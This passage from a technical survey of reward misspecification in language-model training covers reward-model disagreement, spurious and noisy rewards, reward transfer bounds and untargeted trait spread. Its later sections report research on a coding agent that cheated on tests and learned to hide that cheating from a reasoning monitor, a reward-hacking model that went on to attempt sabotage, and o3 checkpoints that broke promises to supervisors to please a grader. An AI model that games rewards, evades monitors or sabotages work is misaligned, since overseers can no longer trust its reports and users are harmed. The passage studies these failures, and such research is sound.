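Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models rank summaries sampled from the policy at different points in its training. The reward models disagreed more as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

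They also tracked the style of the trained policies. About 8% of the responses in the chatbot's preference data contained lists. Five policies each learned from a reward model with a different pretraining seed, and after training, three of them used lists in roughly half their responses. In other respects, all five policies changed in the same direction. Policies that learned to summarize wrote much longer summaries, and policies that learned to be factual wrote shorter responses with fewer numbers. Longer summaries were only slightly more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones, but training greatly exaggerated the difference.

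A random seed can determine whether a chatbot writes lists, while the preference data push every policy toward the same bad habits. These shared habits limit the value of averaging several reward models. On summaries, averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the best-of-64 win rate from 85% to 90% because some of their errors canceled, but the errors they shared remained.

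### What a simulated true reward can show

Both of these studies used a reward model in place of human judges, as most work in this area does. A reward model is cheap and consistent, and it can score every response the policy gives, so researchers can measure exactly how far a proxy reward has drifted from a known target. They can use this method to show that accurate proxies may train policies poorly, or that small proxies fail sooner than large ones. But they can't use it to determine which proxy people would prefer, because the ranking of the proxies may depend on the reward model that replaced the human judges.

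In experiments by Shang and colleagues, the ranking of reward models depended on which one was treated as the true reward. With ArmoRM as the true reward, training Llama 3.2 1B on the reward model RM-Gemma-2B gave a gain of 0.40, slightly more than the 0.38 to 0.39 from five reward models in the Skywork V2 series. With the largest Llama-based Skywork V2 model as the true reward, RM-Gemma-2B gave 0.33 and the same five gave 0.50 to 0.53. The second set of results varied more between runs, but the reversal isn't surprising, since reward models from one developer probably share training data and mistakes. The trained models hardly differed when judged by a GPT model, beating the original 73% of the time with RM-Gemma-2B and 70% to 74% of the time with the five Skywork models.

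A substitute that shares the proxy's errors also underestimates the damage from further training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies, and with a separate language model not trained on those preferences. Further training made the responses worse in more cases according to the separate model.

Benchmarks with known answers, like most of those Malik and colleagues used, avoid shared errors of this kind. But they measure only whether the answer is right. Two language models could get the same scores on all nine benchmarks and still talk to a distressed user in very different ways.

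### Small changes to the reward

Two training runs with an identical reward can produce very different models, so a large change in the model after a small change to the reward doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it. In the formatting experiment by Shang and colleagues, when Qwen3 1.7B was rewarded only for following both instructions, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the other half. The results varied even with a fixed random seed, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable. The model rarely followed both instructions at the start, so the outcome depended on whether it happened to do so often enough early on.

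The distance between the two rewards here is zero by any definition, yet the policies ended up very different, and one of them earned almost nothing. This is consistent with the regret bounds, which cover policies that do well on the proxy, because the failed runs did badly on it. But the experiment shows that comparing two rewards requires several runs of each.

Xu tested small changes at a much larger scale, using a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Training used separate reward models for prompts about safety, human values and general topics. Xu trained one version with the original three reward models and another with a slightly modified safety reward model, keeping everything else the same. The two versions had clearly different scores on several safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data. Scores also changed noticeably in a third version,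 which used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe.

Xu takes these results as evidence that tiny changes in the reward can change the best policy abruptly, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but reports no measure of its size, such as the largest error, the EPIC distance or the share of reversed rankings. A reward model can change little on average but a great deal on a few important prompts. Xu also doesn't report how much two runs with the same rewards would differ. The effect of removing 200 prompts suggests that this training setup was sensitive to many things, possibly including the order of the data or the random seed.

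Even a reliable difference in test scores wouldn't show a discontinuity, because a steep but continuous response would look the same with only two points to compare. To tell them apart, one could train on a series of rewards that move gradually from the original to the modified version, with several runs at each step, and measure the divergence between the policies' responses. A jump that stayed the same size as the steps got smaller would be good evidence for Xu's explanation.

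A better documented case involves a larger change. Xu describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a coding agent learned to cheat on its tests and wrote openly about doing so. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty that applied whenever a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. The new agent passed the tests honestly more often than the first. But the penalty also produced a kind of cheating that the first agent had hardly shown, in which the agent's reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu acknowledges that the size of this change to the reward is also unknown.

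### Random and wrong rewards

In mathematics, very different rewards have sometimes produced similar results. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards for correct answers and, separately, on several spurious rewards. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by about 24. On Llama and OLMo models, the spurious rewards often produced no gain.

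If a random reward gives every response the same chance of being rewarded, all policies have the same average reward and the exact gradient is zero. The improvement must therefore come from the training algorithm and the starting model.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that stops an update once it has changed a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 20% up or down. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85. A 20% increase would take it above 1, so the upper limit never applies, but the lower limit of 0.68 can. Clipping then blocks some updates that make the token less likely but none that make it more likely. With random rewards, these updates would otherwise cancel out, so clipping makes likely tokens even more likely. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain.

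Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, and it gets more answers right when it writes code, even though it can't run it. During training, the share of its responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, with both spurious and correct rewards. The other model families either lacked this habit or didn't benefit from it.

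Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from the same test set, could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, so its training data probably included the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Training may therefore have produced some of the original gain by making memorized answers easier to retrieve.

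These results are consistent with the theorems on reward distance. A large distance means that some policies score well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, not that training will produce them. Random rewards happened to push this model toward good responses. The similar scores are therefore better evidence about Qwen2.5-Math than about the rewards, and a developer who tested a new reward only on that model could easily conclude that the reward worked even if it didn't.

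### When noise is harmless

A noisy reward can be much closer to the true one than its error rate suggests. Suppose an automatic checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, and makes each decision afresh. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. If r is the true reward, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average noisy reward is

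a + (1 − a − b) · r

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, this is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the multiplier is 0.6. The noisy reward ranks all policies correctly, its STARC distance from the true reward is zero, and training with exact gradients follows the same path at 60% of the speed. In practice the noise also makes each gradient estimate less accurate, so training needs more samples. If a and b add up to 1, the reward is purely random, and if they add up to more, training favors wrong answers.

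Flipped preference labels work in a similar way. If fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, most still favor the better response, and a reward model can learn the right order from enough data. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on flipped preferences that scored only 41.4 on their benchmark, but training a language model with it raised the language model's average from 54.1 to 56.4.

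The formula fails if the errors depend on anything besides correctness. If a checker always accepts wrong answers in a certain format, the error doesn't average out, and training can make that format more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong and in this format, and the checker is otherwise perfect. Its overall error rate is 1%, far lower than that of the noisy checker above, but a policy that always gives wrong answers in this format gets full reward.

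## Does similar behavior in training carry over to new situations?

Most of the guarantees so far compare policies in the environment where they were trained. A developer may later train a new policy on the same learned reward in a different environment, as Gleave and colleagues did when they moved the wall in their maze. Or the developer may keep the trained policy and use it on new prompts, as with almost every language model. Retraining exposes any errors in the learned reward that matter in the new environment. A fixed policy no longer receives reward, so its behavior on new prompts depends on how the network generalizes from its training.

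### Retraining in a new environment

In the earlier example of three places, the user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. This does no harm until A closes. If the places are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the user, and the learned reward swaps the last two values, a policy retrained after A closes chooses C over B and loses 0.5, which is all it could still have gained. Comparing the rewards directly would have revealed the problem, since their STARC distance is 0.5 even while A is open, and EPIC's bound extends to new transition probabilities. But computing either distance requires the true reward, which a learner with only demonstrations doesn't have.

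If the user always goes to A, the demonstrations don't show whether they prefer B or C. But if they sometimes go to worse places, and less often the worse the place is, the demonstrations show their full ranking. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) assumes a demonstrator like this, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. With unlimited demonstrations in one environment, a learner can then recover the reward up to potential shaping.

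The remaining uncertainty matters because the reward here depends only on the state and the action. Shaping therefore adds γ times the average potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged in one environment can change it in another.

Demonstrations in a second environment rule out many of these additions. Earlier work showed that if constants are the only additions that leave the optimal policy unchanged in both environments, then perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's two policies determines the reward up to a constant. A reward recovered this way transfers to any environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is not enough when demonstrations are limited.

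In one example, a program is always in one of two rooms, X or Y, and the true reward is 1 in Y and 0 in X. In one environment, the next room is X with probability 0.75 whatever the program does, so the demonstrator acts at random and would do the same if the reward were reversed. In the other environment, the next room is X with probability 0.25, except that one action in room X raises that probability slightly. If the increase is 0.01, the demonstrator takes that action 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% if the reward were reversed. A learner needs nearly 200,000 observed choices to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, so with fewer it could easily infer the reversed reward.

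Now suppose that a new environment lets the program choose, in room X, whether to stay or to move to Y for good. A policy trained on the reversed reward chooses to stay 96% of the time. Its loss is 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness and averaging over the two starting rooms. (The paper's printed transition rule puts the choice in room Y, but the figure of 4.81 matches a choice in room X.)

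### The angle between two environments

The additions that are harmless in an environment form a subspace, the higher-dimensional version of a line or plane. If the learned reward explains the demonstrations in two environments, its difference from the true reward must lie close to both subspaces. If each subspace is a line, the error from limited data widens it into a strip, and the difference must lie where the two strips overlap. This overlap is a small square when the strips cross at a right angle, but a long, thin diamond when they are nearly parallel, so the learned reward can then be far from the true one.

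Principal angles extend this picture to more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first is always zero because adding a constant to the reward is harmless everywhere, so the bound depends on the second, θ.

1. Suppose the demonstrator's behavior is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward in both environments. Then, ignoring shaping in each environment, the learned reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one. The constant σ measures how strongly a change in the reward shows up in behavior.

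2. Two strips that extend this far on either side of their center lines, and cross at angle θ, overlap up to √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ/2) from the crossing point. The two rewards are therefore at most this far apart, ignoring only constants.

3. In any environment, the loss is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η, where η depends on the bonus for randomness. This is the same quadratic pattern as in the earlier bound of ε²/(2β).

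Putting these together, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ/2))

Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound 66 times as large.

A reward learned from demonstrations in only one environment transfers only to similar environments. Even with perfect demonstrations, the bound on the loss is 2D² sin²(θₘₐₓ)/η, where D is the largest distance between any two rewards considered and θₘₐₓ is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. This angle is small when the two environments have similar transition probabilities.

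The bounds show what makes transfer hard, but they are far too loose to certify a learned reward. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a standard entropy bonus with weight 1, ε̂ is multiplied by more than 10¹⁶, even at the best possible angle. With a bonus based on Tsallis entropy instead, the factor is about 35 billion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and reflect a worst case.

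Their experiment supports the claim that the angle affects transfer. They inferred a reward from demonstrators on two grids, each with wind from a different direction, and then used it to train policies on a grid with wind from a third direction and on one where the actions had swapped meanings. Stronger wind made the demonstrators' environments differ more, which increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward transferred better.

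### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

A developer who can choose the environments should avoid those that leave the same questions about the reward unanswered. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. For each available environment, it calculates how strongly the best policy would change if the reward changed in a given direction. Demonstrations in that environment are most informative about the directions with the strongest effect. The algorithm totals the information gathered so far and selects the environment where the next demonstration would add the most missing information.

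These calculations require a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that visits every environment in turn. After that, the upper bound on the loss in any of the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, not on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however many demonstrations there are, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

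Villin and colleagues tested this on sets of 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions each. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Training environments with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
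| An earlier active method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavior copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are redundant and others are unusual. If the environments are all about equally different, visiting each in turn is nearly as good. The last two rows show that a reward doesn't always transfer better than a policy. With demonstrations from a single environment, copying the demonstrator's behavior worked better than inferring a reward and retraining on it.

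The savings were larger in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice without the warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations collected by visiting the mazes in turn. The version with the warm-up, which is the one the guarantees cover, caught up after about 60. The algorithm often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which reveals that all the other squares have the same reward.

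All of these environments are small, and the demonstrators behaved exactly as the learner assumed. Skalse and Abate's results on incorrect models of the demonstrator suggest that this assumption matters.

### When a fixed policy meets new prompts

GRPO, PPO and similar methods compute each update only from the responses the policy sampled and their scores. Suppose two reward functions agree on every response sampled during a training run, and we train one policy on each, with the same starting point and the same random numbers. The first batch of responses is the same in both runs, so the scores and the first update are the same. The second batch is then the same too, and so on through the end of training. Both runs therefore produce the same network, which behaves identically on every prompt, no matter how much the reward functions differ on responses that were never sampled.

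Two different rewards can easily produce the same policy in training if they rarely disagree. Suppose they differ only on responses that the policy gives once in ten million times. If training samples a million responses, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is one where the rewards differ. In that case, one of the rewards could give an enormous bonus for sabotage in those rare responses without affecting the policy.

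Agreement on the sampled responses guarantees that the two runs match, but not that either policy behaves well on new prompts. Even training on the true reward can't guarantee that. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Prompts included someone else's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then tested the model on questions where every suggestion was wrong. If the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong one. If they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or if the training prompts had no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. This is probably because following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, which is right a quarter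 of the time.

The training reward was the true reward, so no distance between rewards could have predicted this failure. The density ratio of the prompts is more informative. When suggestions are right 90% of the time in training, a model that always follows them earns 0.9, which is 0.1 less than a perfect model. If every suggestion in the test is wrong, the model earns 0, a loss of 1. Prompts with wrong suggestions are ten times as common in the test as in training, and the loss is also ten times as large.

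The earlier density-ratio argument shows that if no prompt is more than K times as common after deployment as in training, a policy's average regret relative to the best policy grows at most K-fold. There is no such limit if deployment includes a kind of prompt that never appeared in training.

### How untargeted traits spread

Soubki and colleagues describe the spread of habits like following suggestions with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Let s be 1 if the response has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of responses with the trait after the update is the average of ωs over the old policy's responses. Since ω averages 1, the share changes by

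average of ωs − average of s = covariance of ω and s

For example, if 20% of responses have the trait and the update makes those responses 5% more likely on average, the share rises to 21%. The trait spreads because it is common among the responses that the update makes more likely, even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

In the arithmetic experiment, this formula matched, to within 0.033, the final change in how often models followed wrong suggestions. But calculating ω requires the policy after the update, so the formula can account for a change only after it has happened, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

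A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in much more serious ways. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for training. It then cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, although the training tasks had rewarded neither. After safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

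The researchers reduced this spread by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The grader still rewarded the same cheating, but the model generalized differently. This is further evidence that the scores alone don't determine what a model learns.

### Models that aim at the grader

One explanation for the wider misbehavior is that models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects a grader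 to notice. It behaves as intended, but for a reason that may not apply when nobody is checking.

If the grader scores only the final answer, this model gets the same scores as a model with no tendency to cheat, as long as their answers match. Training then can't favor one over the other, so a more accurate reward doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Højmark and colleagues separate the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

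| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the preference changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

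One set of documents may be more persuasive than the other without anyone having noticed, and the results cover only the kinds of task tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this shows only that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

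One hypothesis is that the variety of training tasks affects which strategies training reinforces most. If 10,000 updates cover 100 kinds of task equally, 100 updates reinforce a habit that works on only one kind, while up to 10,000 can reinforce a strategy that works on all of them, such as figuring out what the grader will reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant even when it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across environments.

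Trying to do what the user wants is also such a strategy, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over good intentions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training as well as possible. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then scores higher than one that does what people intended.

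### Do trained policies pursue their reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained policy need not pursue its reward at all. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and similar contexts trigger those computations again. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example based on Turner's essay, in which an AI grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its vision. The AI need not aim to maximize reward, or even to keep the place clean.

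If this is right, the distance between two reward functions may be a poor guide to behavior in deployment, because the policy contains neither. In a well-known experiment that fits this view, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a level but learned to run to the right instead. The reward function was correct, but both strategies earned full reward in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) argue that there is still no principled account of how an agent's training history determines such outcomes. They studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 new environments.

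The reply is that closeness still limits what training reinforces, even if the policy never represents the reward. The three-step argument for regret also works in the other direction. For a language model that receives one score per response, let the proxy be within ε of the true reward on every response. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the proxy. Then

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*) ≤ [J(π̂) + ε] − [J(π*) − ε] ≤ 2ε

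The last step holds because π̂ can't earn more true reward than π*. So even a policy that exploits the proxy perfectly outscores the best well-intentioned policy by at most 2ε in training. If ε is 0.01, exploitation earns at most an extra 0.02 per response.

The effect of this small advantage depends on optimization pressure. Suppose a model's written reasoning shows whether it is aiming at the grader, and responses that do so score 0.02 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes penalized reward multiplies the odds of such responses by only about 1.2, but at β = 0.001 it multiplies them by about 485 million.

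The 2ε limit doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded policies training will find. In the coin experiment, ε was zero, so neither strategy had an advantage, and the outcome depended on the network and the levels it trained on. A more accurate reward could not have helped, but levels with the coin in different places would have given the two strategies different scores.

Whether policies pursue reward may also differ between models, and the late o3 checkpoints are evidence that some do in some contexts. On a new prompt, a reward-seeking policy does what it believes a grader would reward. The scores of responses never sampled in training could therefore affect its behavior, but only through its beliefs about those scores. Højmark and colleagues changed such beliefs using only invented documents.
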